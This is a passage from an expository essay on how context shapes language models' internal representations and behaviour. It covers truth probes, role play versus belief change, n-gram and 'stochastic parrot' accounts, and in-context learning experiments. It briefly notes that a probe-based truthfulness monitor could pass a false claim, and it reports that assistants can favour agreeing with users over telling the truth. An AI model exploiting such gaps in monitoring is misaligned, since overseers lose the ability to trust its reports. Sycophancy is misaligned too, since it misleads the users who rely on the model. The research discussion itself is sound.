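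They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations and estimates whether the answer is factual. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the correct answer and $a^-$ the incorrect one. They summarised the results in a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are reversed, it subtracts 5. A margin near zero means that the probe cannot distinguish the answers, while a clearly negative margin means that it distinguishes them but labels them the wrong way round.

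The first test used a short conversation in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the model gives two false answers. The probe, trained on questions with no conversation before them, had a large positive margin at the start. The margin fell after the declaration and became negative after the false answers. The margin of a similar probe for ethical answers also changed sign.

This need not mean that the model's representation of truth had changed, because the probe could have learned to detect the expected answer instead of the true one. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so in ordinary contexts the two are the same. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a stricter probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, so that it had to find a direction that marks the true answer even when the conversation calls for a false one.

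Next, they placed two finished conversations in Gemma's context as though Gemma had taken part in them. One, from an earlier paper by Shanahan and Singler, was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The stricter probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed too.

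| Questions | Accuracy with no prior context (%) | On opposite day (%) | After the consciousness conversation (%) | After the chakras conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Guessing would give about 50%, so 0% on the chakras questions is a complete reversal rather than confusion. Accuracy also fell on questions slightly outside the topic. After the conversation in which Gemma had called itself a god, it did much worse on questions such as whether it is a large language model.

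The probe reversed in much the same way when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of using a borrowed one. The reversal appeared at about the depth where the probe first became reliable, roughly a third of the way through the layers, and persisted through the later ones. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion one. The 4-billion one barely changed, possibly because it makes less use of context in general.

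Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering. They found a direction in the activations just before the answer that predicts whether the answer will be "yes", and pushed the activations along it. This made Gemma more likely to say yes to the chakras questions when there was no prior context, but more likely to say no after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the push shifted the answers the same way with or without a prior conversation.

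The reversal is hard to reconcile with Bigelow and colleagues' equation, in which each unit of steering strength adds the same amount to the log odds in every context. A fixed amount cannot raise the odds in one context and lower them in another, so the equation probably holds only when the context does not change what the steering direction means.

Other tools for interpreting models, such as sparse autoencoders, depend on the same assumption. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, and researchers usually give each feature one meaning for the whole text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Priors in Time* that such methods neglect how representations change over a context, and Lampinen and colleagues agree. Because of these changes, a monitor that checks whether a model represents its own statement as factual could pass a false claim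 about chakras.

It is less certain how much had changed inside Gemma. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a below-chance probe score does not by itself show that a model has stopped representing the truth. It recommends training probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts, as Lampinen and colleagues did with opposite day, and comparing a frozen probe with one refitted in the new context. A new probe trained on the chakras conversation might still separate true answers from false ones along a different direction. The experiments do show that a direction that still separated true answers from false ones in opposite day stopped doing so in the conversations.

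Even a reliable probe would capture only part of what people mean by belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) also trains a probe at the first turn and follows it through later ones. It cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction that predicts whether a model's answer is accurate was nearly at right angles to the one behind its stated confidence, so either could change without the other.

Lampinen and colleagues list further limits. They tested few conversations and concepts. They took the main measurements after the answer, so these measurements cannot show that the representations caused it. They ran the steering experiments at a different position in the text. They also do not know the mechanism behind the changes.

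### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the changes fit a description of language models as role players. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in 2023 that role play explains the behaviour of dialogue agents better than human-like mental states do. On this account, the chakras conversation puts the model in the role of a mystic, and its activations reorganise to suit that role, much as the persona selection model would predict.

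The rival interpretation is that the context changes what the model believes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, identify a model's beliefs with what it says when asked and what it does when given a choice of actions. A belief shift is then a change in either once some context $c$ has built up:

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\to\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

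where $\varnothing$ is the empty context. The added context may come from another agent that is trying to persuade the model, or from ordinary work such as reading and research. This definition makes belief shifts easy to measure, but it also counts opposite day as one, and nobody would say that a child who plays the game has changed their mind about whether the sun is hot. It therefore cannot settle whether a model is playing a role.

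The best evidence for role play comes from a scripted argument between two language models, in which one claimed they were conscious and the other denied it. As Gemma processed the script, the probe's margin swung back and forth each time the speaker changed. All the earlier arguments were still in the context, so if Gemma had only been accumulating evidence, its representations should have drifted rather than alternated.

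Two other results are harder to interpret. The representations changed much less when the context held a science-fiction story, about a civilisation inside the sun or a language model that becomes conscious, than after the conversations. Role play explains this, because an author need not share the characters' opinions. But a model that updated its beliefs sensibly would also ignore fiction, which is poor evidence about the world. The similarity between borrowed conversations and Gemma's own is also ambiguous, since both put the same sort of text in the context.

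Models may change some answers simply to agree with the user. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that assistants can favour agreeing with the user over telling the truth. It also describes tests such as FlipFlop, which challenges a model's answer and records whether the model changes it. Giving way is a fault only if the original answer was right, so some newer tests measure how models respond to correct suggestions as well as misleading ones.

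Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, offer a way to separate these possibilities. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, because both influence what a model says. They recommend observing behaviour while varying the evidence and the stakes separately.

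By that standard, the chakras answers look more like acceptance. Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the conversation, in which the user mentioned an evaluation and asked the model to review its earlier replies, and the model criticised them. The exchange contained little new evidence about chakras, but it moved the representations a good part of the way back, without reaching a positive margin. A stable belief should not have moved so far. The test is only suggestive, because the exchange both changed the model's role and supplied its criticisms.

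### One neuron, several effects

Context can also change what a single part of a network does. *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simple example with two weights, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2)$, which is zero whenever the sum is negative.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Both weights | Only the weight on $x_1$ | Only the weight on $x_2$ |
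|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the input $(1, 1)$, removing the weight on $x_1$ lowers the output by 2, and the outputs produced by each weight separately add up to the total. For $(-1, 1)$, removing the same weight raises the output by 1, and the separate outputs no longer add up to the total. Although the weight is 2 in both cases, how much it contributes can be determined only for a specified input.

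Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found a similar dependence in three Qwen3 models. They asked each model to choose a number within a range, where any number in the range is correct, and identified one MLP unit that influences the choice. In Qwen3-4B, switching the unit off raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77% when the range was 1 to 40. The weights fix the line along which such a unit's output to the residual stream lies, but not the strength of that output.

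Huang and Liu changed the unit's activation slightly and recorded how the probabilities of the possible first digits changed for seven ranges. The direct effects of the unit's output on the final scores pointed in almost the same direction across ranges, with average cosine similarities of 0.996, 0.993 and 0.998 in the three models, where 1 means identical directions. When they also included the effects through later layers, the similarities fell to 0.66, 0.53 and 0.78. For the range 21 to 40, the later layers cancelled most of the direct effect.

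To find where the differences arose, they repeated the measurements with the outputs of the later MLPs held at their usual values. This removed between 60% and 85% of the difference between ranges. It also removed at least 95% of the squared difference between an ordinary request and one that asked for all numbers to be equally likely. They did not run the same test on comparison units, so this unit may be unusual.

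The key-value picture of Geva and colleagues therefore needs amending. A context can activate a stored pattern, but the pattern's effect depends on how the layers above it respond, and their response also depends on the context. Huang and Liu also found that copying the unit's activation between a run with the equal-probability request and a run with the ordinary one, in either direction, closed less than 2% of the gap between the two outputs on average. Manipulating the unit can change the model's choice, but the unit accounts for little of the difference that the instruction makes.

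### Are the rules of change in the weights?

Someone who thinks that behaviour is in the weights can accept all these results, because fixed weights determine how a conversation changes the activations. The same conversation about chakras reversed the representations of one Gemma model and barely moved those of a smaller one, so the difference must come from the networks and not the text. The rules by which context changes a model's internal states would then be in the weights, just as the basis of salt's solubility is in the salt.

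This is correct, and a dispositional view should agree, since Lewis's definition also puts the basis of a disposition in the object. But the defender has then accepted that the weights hold a rule for turning contexts into dispositions, and that the particular dispositions exist only once there is a context. This leaves the defender with the weakest claim, that the weights determine all of a model's responses. That claim doesn't support the stronger ones, that training stored the particular behaviour or that each component has one meaning that someone could look up.

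A stronger defence would need to predict behaviour from the weights, just as a chemist who knows how the ions in salt are bound can explain why it dissolves in water and not in oil. For Gemma, this would mean working out from its weights that a conversation about chakras reverses its answers about chakras but leaves its general knowledge nearly intact. Lampinen and colleagues learned this by running the conversations. Methods such as parameter decomposition may eventually make such predictions possible. If they do, researchers will be able to read the rules from the weights, although the behaviour will still need a context.

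A weakness of the fourth view is that every behaviour depends on weights and context together. Water adds no information when it dissolves salt, but a context can supply anything from a hint to the whole answer. A stored table and a copying rule both need weights and context, so explaining the difference between them still requires asking what training stored.

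## The view that the behaviour is nothing more than text statistics

On the deflationary view, training stored only information about which words tend to follow which. If a chatbot gives sound advice about a lease, it does so because many people have written about leases and the model continues the conversation the way such texts usually go.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the view its best-known form in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language as a system of signs, each of which pairs a form, such as a written word, with a meaning. They argue that training text contains only the forms. It leaves out what the writer wanted to tell a reader and what the writer thought that reader already knew, so a model cannot learn these things. Readers supply the meaning of a model's output themselves, because people interpret any fluent text as though somebody meant it.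 Bender and colleagues therefore call a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random), which haphazardly stitches together forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning".

In an interview for Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Bender described language models' behaviour as pattern recognition, in which the system reproduces patterns from its training data wherever people deploy it. Her view does not seem to have softened, since she classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines" in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

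Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who prompts a model is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question when the prompt is "The first person to walk on the Moon was", and "little star" is a good answer when the prompt is "Twinkle twinkle". The first continuation states a fact about the world and the second only completes a rhyme, but the model's task is the same. Knowing that "little" probably follows "Twinkle twinkle" is not knowing a fact about the world, because the phrase doesn't state one. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is.

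Many readers took this to mean that a model is just a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. The point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and the word becomes more appropriate as a system gains cameras, tools and a body for finding things out. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which Shanahan co-wrote, describes current models as "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

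### Knowledge that does not guide behaviour

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, allows that chatbots have knowledge in the sense that a book does, but argues that they never act on it. The main example is chess, where a chatbot can recite all the rules, including obscure ones, and then make an illegal move. On Broersen's account, its moves come from the games in its training data and its recital comes from the rulebooks, with nothing to connect the two. They usually agree only because the people who wrote both knew the rules. More training would strengthen this correlation between the chatbot's knowledge and its behaviour, but would not make the knowledge cause the behaviour.

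A thought experiment supports this view. If a model were trained on texts that all state the rules of chess wrongly but report only legal games, it would learn to recite the false rules while playing by the true ones, and next-token prediction would not penalise the inconsistency.

That seems right, but it shows only that the training method doesn't guarantee a connection between what a model says and what it does, not that real models lack one. People who grow up with a bad grammar book also recite false rules while speaking correctly, and nobody infers that their stated beliefs never guide what they do. Smolin and Wilder's experiments also count against the claim that a chatbot's statements never guide its behaviour, because the models' answers depended partly on reasoning they had just written. The illegal moves are good evidence for the weaker claim that a model can state a rule correctly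 and still fail to apply it.

### Two readings of "statistical"

The word "statistical" can describe how developers trained a model or how the model produces its answers. On the weak reading, it means only that training pushed the model to match the distribution of some body of text. This is true of pre-training, and of any predictor trained this way, whatever happens inside it. Suppose the training text includes many sums such as "4,718 + 2,365 = 7,083". A model can lower its loss on these by storing the answers or by learning to add. The weak reading is consistent with either, since both help the model match the distribution.

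In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly compares calling a language model a pattern matcher to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water". The description of the river is correct, but it does not explain why the river takes its particular course. Similarly, in Marr's terms, "pattern matcher" names the model's task without describing the steps the model uses to perform it.

For current assistants, even the weak reading needs an amendment. After pre-training, developers usually train a model on rewards, for instance for correct answers. In one common form of this training, a penalty keeps the model close to its pre-trained distribution $p_0$, and the best possible result is

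$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a correct answer to which the pre-trained model gives a probability of 1%. If the reward for being right is seven times $\beta$ and wrong answers get nothing, the probability rises to about 92%. The resulting distribution no longer matches that of any text people wrote. Shanahan maintains that the point about prompting survives such fine-tuning, and it may, but "text statistics" is then a loose name for what the model learned.

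In its strong form, the view is that a model's behaviour follows surface frequencies, meaning how often particular words, phrases and tasks occur in the training text. Researchers can test this claim and could find it false. Bender and colleagues do not hold it in its simplest form, since they point out that transformers use much more context than older models based on word counts.

### Matching a model with word counts

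Those older models are called n-gram models. To predict the next word, an n-gram model looks only at the last $n-1$ words and counts what followed them in a body of text:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{t-n+1}, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(x_{t-n+1}, \dots, x_{t-1}, x_t)}{\text{count}(x_{t-n+1}, \dots, x_{t-1})}$$

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in". With $n = 3$, the model predicts the next word from "city in" alone, so "London" has no influence. A larger $n$ would help, but most long sequences never occur in any corpus, so in practice $n$ is limited to about 4 or 5.

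*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how closely more flexible counting rules could match a transformer. Each rule keeps some recent tokens, drops others, and lets others be anything. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those exact words, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". There are 378 such rules for contexts of up to seven tokens. For a model with 160 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, the best rule's top prediction agreed with the model's 79% of the time. On Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

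These numbers support the deflationary view less strongly than they seem to, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each context after seeing the model's prediction. With hundreds of rules available, finding one that matches a known prediction is much easier than forecasting the prediction. A forecast would require knowing in advance which rule applies, and that might depend on the whole context in some complicated way. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation. Nguyen also sets aside in-context learning, such as copying an invented name from the prompt, which no count from the training text could predict.

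Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, ran a fairer test by using one fixed formula for all contexts. They took 1,418 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and recorded the probability each snapshot gave to words in sentences it had not been trained on. They tried to predict the logarithm of that probability from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

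At their peak early in training, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance. The share then dropped, most in the largest models, but stayed above half. During this later phase, the largest models also began to improve on standard benchmarks. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found a similar trend with size. The correlation between models' predictions and five-word counts was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

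Word counts are good evidence about what comes next, so any good predictor will agree with them much of the time. This agreement doesn't show that models do at least half of their work by counting. The trend is more informative, since larger models moved away from the counts as they improved. All of these models are also tiny by the standards of 2026.

People's reading may follow word counts more closely than large models' predictions do. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, start from the finding that transformers have become so good at predicting words that they are now worse at predicting how long readers look at them. The models that best predicted reading time were those whose predictions most resembled n-gram counts.

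### Accuracy that follows frequency

The best evidence for the strong reading comes from errors. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues gave models tasks in which the frequency of the answer should make no difference. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely. Models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of similar difficulty.

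A program that decoded the letters one by one would not show this gap. But the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4 skipped the decoding and guessed a likely sentence, because a model that decodes imperfectly and combines the result with what it expects to read would show the gap too. Suppose that there are two candidate sentences, and that the decoding favours the correct one by some ratio. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the correct sentence:

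| Evidence from decoding | Both sentences equally common | Wrong sentence 100 times more common |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 95% | 17% |
| 2,000 to 1 | 99.95% | 95% |

When decoding is weak, the answer depends mostly on which sentence is more common. This effect shrinks as decoding improves, but it doesn't disappear. Results for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fit this pattern. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 did far better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It was still more accurate on likely answers and common tasks, and used fewer reasoning tokens on them.

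These tests are old, and better models may have closed much of the gap since. They still show that frequency in the training text affects accuracy even when it is irrelevant to the task. This matters to anyone who relies on a model for unusual work, but it doesn't show that frequency explains all of a model's behaviour.

### A lookup table of every conversation

The most extreme deflationary hypothesis is that a language model only looks up stored answers. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, whose builders had stored a sensible reply to everything an interrogator might say. It would converse as well as a person, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, because it only retrieves what its builders wrote. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis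 about language models. This is a reasonable starting point because networks can memorise a great deal, and passing a test is weak evidence of anything more if the questions and answers were in the training data.

Taken literally, the hypothesis fails because a model has too few weights to store every sensible text. If only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would still be $10^{20}$ sensible texts of twenty tokens. GPT-3 has $1.75 \times 10^{11}$ weights, so each weight would have to store more than 500 million of them. A model must therefore compress what it learns, and the remaining question is what kind of compression it uses. Millière and Buckner argue that models can repeat long passages of their training data and can also blend patterns from it flexibly enough to produce something new.

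Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, answer the deflationary view with evidence about how networks work internally. One example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to solve new ones. At this point the network usually becomes simpler by standard measures of complexity, as one would expect if it had replaced memorised answers with a rule.

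Another piece of evidence is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for pictures of it. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. So the feature helped to produce talk of the bridge, and was not just correlated with it.

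Training built this feature from co-occurrences of words and images, as a defender of the deflationary view could point out. But this supports only the weak reading, because a feature that responds to the bridge under any description no longer depends on particular words. Beckmann and Queloz think that a single model also uses cruder mechanisms, including repeating memorised passages and relying on shallow word correlations, so the useful question is which mechanism it uses on a given task.

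### Proofs that no training text contained

In 2026, models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so their training text could not have contained the solutions. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI described how its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that in December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. Formal versions of both results passed computer proof checkers, which accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six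 months, during a wave of AI results.

This rules out the hypothesis that models only retrieve, since there was no solution to retrieve. It also rules out the strong reading as a complete account of what models do, because a proof's correctness depends on how its steps fit together, often over many pages, and not on how common its phrases are. A proof checker could not have made up for a system that merely produced plausible-looking mathematics. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and any error ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will produce a correct proof about once in seven attempts, so a checker can easily find one. At 90%, it will take about 1.4 billion attempts. Checking each step separately would catch invalid steps sooner, but it would not show which of the many valid steps lead towards the theorem.

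The proofs no doubt reuse known lemmas and techniques, as human proofs do. Someone could still call this recombining patterns from the training text, if the patterns include ways of arguing and something in the system selects the ones that fit. That is compatible with the weak reading, which no mathematical result could refute. The frequency effects that McCoy and colleagues measured are also compatible with it, because a model can prove a new theorem and still make more mistakes on rare tasks.

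The proofs are harder to reconcile with Broersen's claim that what a chatbot states never guides what it does, since later steps in a long proof have to use earlier lemmas as they were stated. Bender and colleagues said that models stitch forms together haphazardly and without reference to meaning. The proofs refute the first part of that claim but do not settle the second. A proof checker manipulates symbols by their form alone, so mathematics is the field in which a system that had learned only form should do best.

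## Does context only select, or can it also teach?

When a model answers correctly after a few examples, the examples may have taught it a new mapping or only shown it which stored mapping to use. This is hard to settle for a large language model, because nobody can check everything in its training text. It is much easier for a small network trained on artificial data, because researchers know every source behind the data and can test the network on a new one.

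### A network whose training data is known

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ random Markov chains over ten symbols. Each chain is a ten-by-ten table of the probabilities of the next symbol given the current one. The researchers compared the networks' predictions, on both the training chains and new ones, with those of four ideal strategies.

| | Using how often each symbol occurs | Using which symbol follows which |
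|---|---|---|
| Estimating from the sequence | Predict the symbols that have been common so far | Predict what has followed the current symbol so far |
| Identifying a stored chain | Find the training chain with similar symbol frequencies and use its table | Find the training chain with similar transitions and use its table |

Suppose the current symbol is C, and that earlier in the sequence D followed C three times and F followed it once. A network that estimates transitions will favour D. A network that identifies chains will use the whole sequence to identify its source, say chain 17, and then output the probabilities stored for C in that chain during training. It can do this even if C has not occurred earlier in the sequence. Identification also takes less text, since picking out one of 64 chains requires only 6 bits, while a full table has 90 independent probabilities. But this method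 gives wrong answers for a chain that was not in the training data.

To find the circuits behind these strategies, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks that estimated transitions did so with an induction head, which found all earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged what came next.

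Networks that identified chains used a different circuit. The first attention layer brings the previous symbol to each position, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current symbol $s_n$ to produce the prediction:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad p(s_{n+1}) = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

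The circuit needs the first MLP. If a pair's vector were only the sum of one vector for each symbol, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs, and the circuit could not distinguish ABABABAB from AABBAABB.

The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues copied it from a sequence generated by one chain into a run on a sequence from another, the network predicted with the first chain's transition table. Simple classifiers could recover each training chain's probability from $\varphi_n$, but not the transition probabilities. So the selection view is correct in detail for these networks, which hold the posterior over the training chains in a vector.

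Which circuit a network ends up with depends on the number of chains.

| Chains in the training data | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network goes from estimating symbol frequencies to identifying stored chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It suddenly starts to estimate transitions, and later reverts to identifying stored chains |
| More than about 7,000 | It starts to estimate transitions and continues to do so |

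Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a competition between memorisation and the induction head. If the network's prediction is a blend of two circuits' predictions, $\vartheta p_a + (1-\vartheta)p_b$, gradient descent changes circuit $a$ in proportion to $\vartheta$ and circuit $b$ in proportion to $1-\vartheta$. It also raises the share of whichever circuit currently predicts better, so a small early lead grows even if the other circuit would eventually have been better. More chains slow memorisation but not the formation of the induction head, so with enough chains the induction head gains the lead and comes to dominate the prediction.

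The experiments support this explanation. When 64 networks that differed only in their random seed were trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others still had none after 50,000 steps. Slowing the part of training that builds the induction head doubled the threshold, although it did not change what the network could represent. Speeding up memorisation, by labelling each sequence with the chain it came from, raised the threshold tenfold.

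The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage. The time before a network reverts to memorised chains grows as $1/(K_2 - K)^2$, where $K_2$ is the threshold, so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples that time. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from these times. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that networks memorise gives about 5,000. In a simplified version of the identifying circuit, removing one layer from the MLP that turns $\varphi_n$ into predictions cut the threshold to a tenth of its value, while adding a layer to the MLP that encodes the pairs made little difference. The limit therefore probably comes from the difficulty of retrieving so many tables rather than of telling the chains apart.

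In this setting, context can teach. A network trained on enough chains predicts well on a chain created after training ended, and it can only have learned that chain's 90 probabilities from the sequence.

The simplified identifying circuit cannot form an induction head, but it too learned to predict new chains when $K$ was large and $\varphi_n$ had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold a whole table. A task vector can therefore either point to a stored task or describe a new one, so finding a task vector in a language model does not show that the task was stored.

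### Number of tasks

The regression experiments in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* show the same division, and a small example makes clear what each kind of network does with a new task. Suppose that training used only the slopes −1 and 1, that the noise has variance 0.25, and that the context contains $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which lie on a line with slope 2. A Bayesian predictor limited to the training tasks weights each stored slope by

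$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{2 \times 0.25}\Big)$$

The sum of squared errors is 5 for slope 1 and 45 for slope −1, so nearly all the weight goes to slope 1. More examples from the new line will shift even more weight to this wrong slope. Ridge regression, which can return any slope, gives $10/5.25 \approx 1.9$ and gets closer to 2 with every example.

In these experiments, more training on a fixed set of tasks moved the network's predictions towards those of the limited predictor below the threshold, and towards ridge regression above it. The threshold of roughly 2,900 tasks given earlier was for a four-layer network. For a larger network with eight layers, it was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Penalising large weights during training lowered the threshold. These results fit the idea of a storage limit, since a network with more capacity can memorise more tasks. A larger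 model trained on the same data might therefore learn less from context, although developers usually give larger models more varied data as well.

### Bursty data and rare items

In both studies, every training sequence came from a single task, so the context was always useful. This is not always true of ordinary text, and Chan and colleagues asked which properties of such text lead a network to learn from context. They used the handwritten characters described earlier. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could have memorised the labels.

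One property that mattered was burstiness, the tendency of a word, such as a surname in a news report, to occur several times in one document and then not again for a long time. Chan and colleagues imitated it with sequences in which the character to be labelled had already appeared three times with its label. The more of these sequences the training data contained, the better the networks learned from context and the less they stored in their weights. Learning from context also required many different characters, each of them rare, and it improved as their number rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800.

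Two further changes had the same effect. One gave each character several possible labels but kept the label fixed within a sequence, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a document. The other used many different drawings of each character, which made the task harder but hindered memorisation more than it hindered learning from context.

In most of these experiments, networks that were good at memorising characters were poor at learning new ones from context, and vice versa. The exception was when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in English. Those networks memorised the common characters, but never the rare ones, and could also learn new characters from context. When the skew was stronger, the networks got worse at learning from context.

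Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn from context on this data. This limit is not general, since the recurrent network of Riechers and colleagues learned to carry a name forward through a text.

### Why learning from context can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on the same kind of data for up to 50 million steps. The networks first became good at learning from context, then slowly lost the ability while their training loss kept falling. This happened even though the context always contained enough information to answer. Network depth had no consistent effect on this decline. The decline was slower with more characters and with moderately skewed frequencies, and a penalty on large weights may have prevented it.

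In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer network and found something odder than the obvious explanation, that memorised labels had taken over. Suppose that in training character X always has the label 24 and character Y always has the label 25. At test time the context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network is asked to label X. When tested midway through training, it answers 25, the label in the context. At the end of training it answers 24, the label stored in its weights.

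But the network could give the memorised answer only if that label was in the context. When 24 appeared next to an unrelated character, the network chose it for X over the other label present 98.7% of the time, and it did hardly better than chance when 24 was absent. The final strategy is therefore selection, in which the context supplies the candidate labels and the network uses its weights to choose among them.

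The shift from learning to selecting also required very little change in the model. The second-layer heads, which copy a label to the output, stayed almost the same, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

The two strategies helped each other at first. When the researchers changed the labels in every sequence, which made memorising useless, the network took a very long time to learn from context. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on fixed labels. An attention head that copies from the context may therefore be part of either strategy, so finding one does not show which strategy the model is using.

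Two findings suggest that a language model would not necessarily lose the ability in the same way. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, learning from context no longer faded when one of the drawings in the context was identical to the one to be labelled. Text is similar because a repeated word is the same token each time, whereas two drawings of a character differ. In the Markov-chain study, networks reverted to stored chains only if they could store enough of them, and ordinary text probably has far more names, facts and one-off conventions than any model can memorise. These are inferences from very small networks, but the ability has clearly survived in models trained on enormous amounts of text.

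The fading also depends on architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reproduced it on handwritten characters. Networks that reused their layers, either by copying them as the network grew or by running the same ones several times, kept more of the ability but memorised less than an ordinary network of the same depth. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, suspect that the conflict arises because one vector has to represent both the character and the information about it in the context. Their design computes the two separately and did well at both kinds of learning on artificial tasks.

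### Changing the labels in a prompt

For language models, researchers began with a simpler approach. They changed the labels of the examples in a prompt, such as by labelling a favourable film review as negative, and checked whether this affected the model's answers.

| Condition | Label after the favourable review | What a good score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognising the task or learning it |
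| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognising the task in spite of the labels |
| Abstract | A symbol such as "0", the same throughout the prompt | Learning which symbol stands for which class |
| Flipped | "negative" | Learning to reverse the usual labels |

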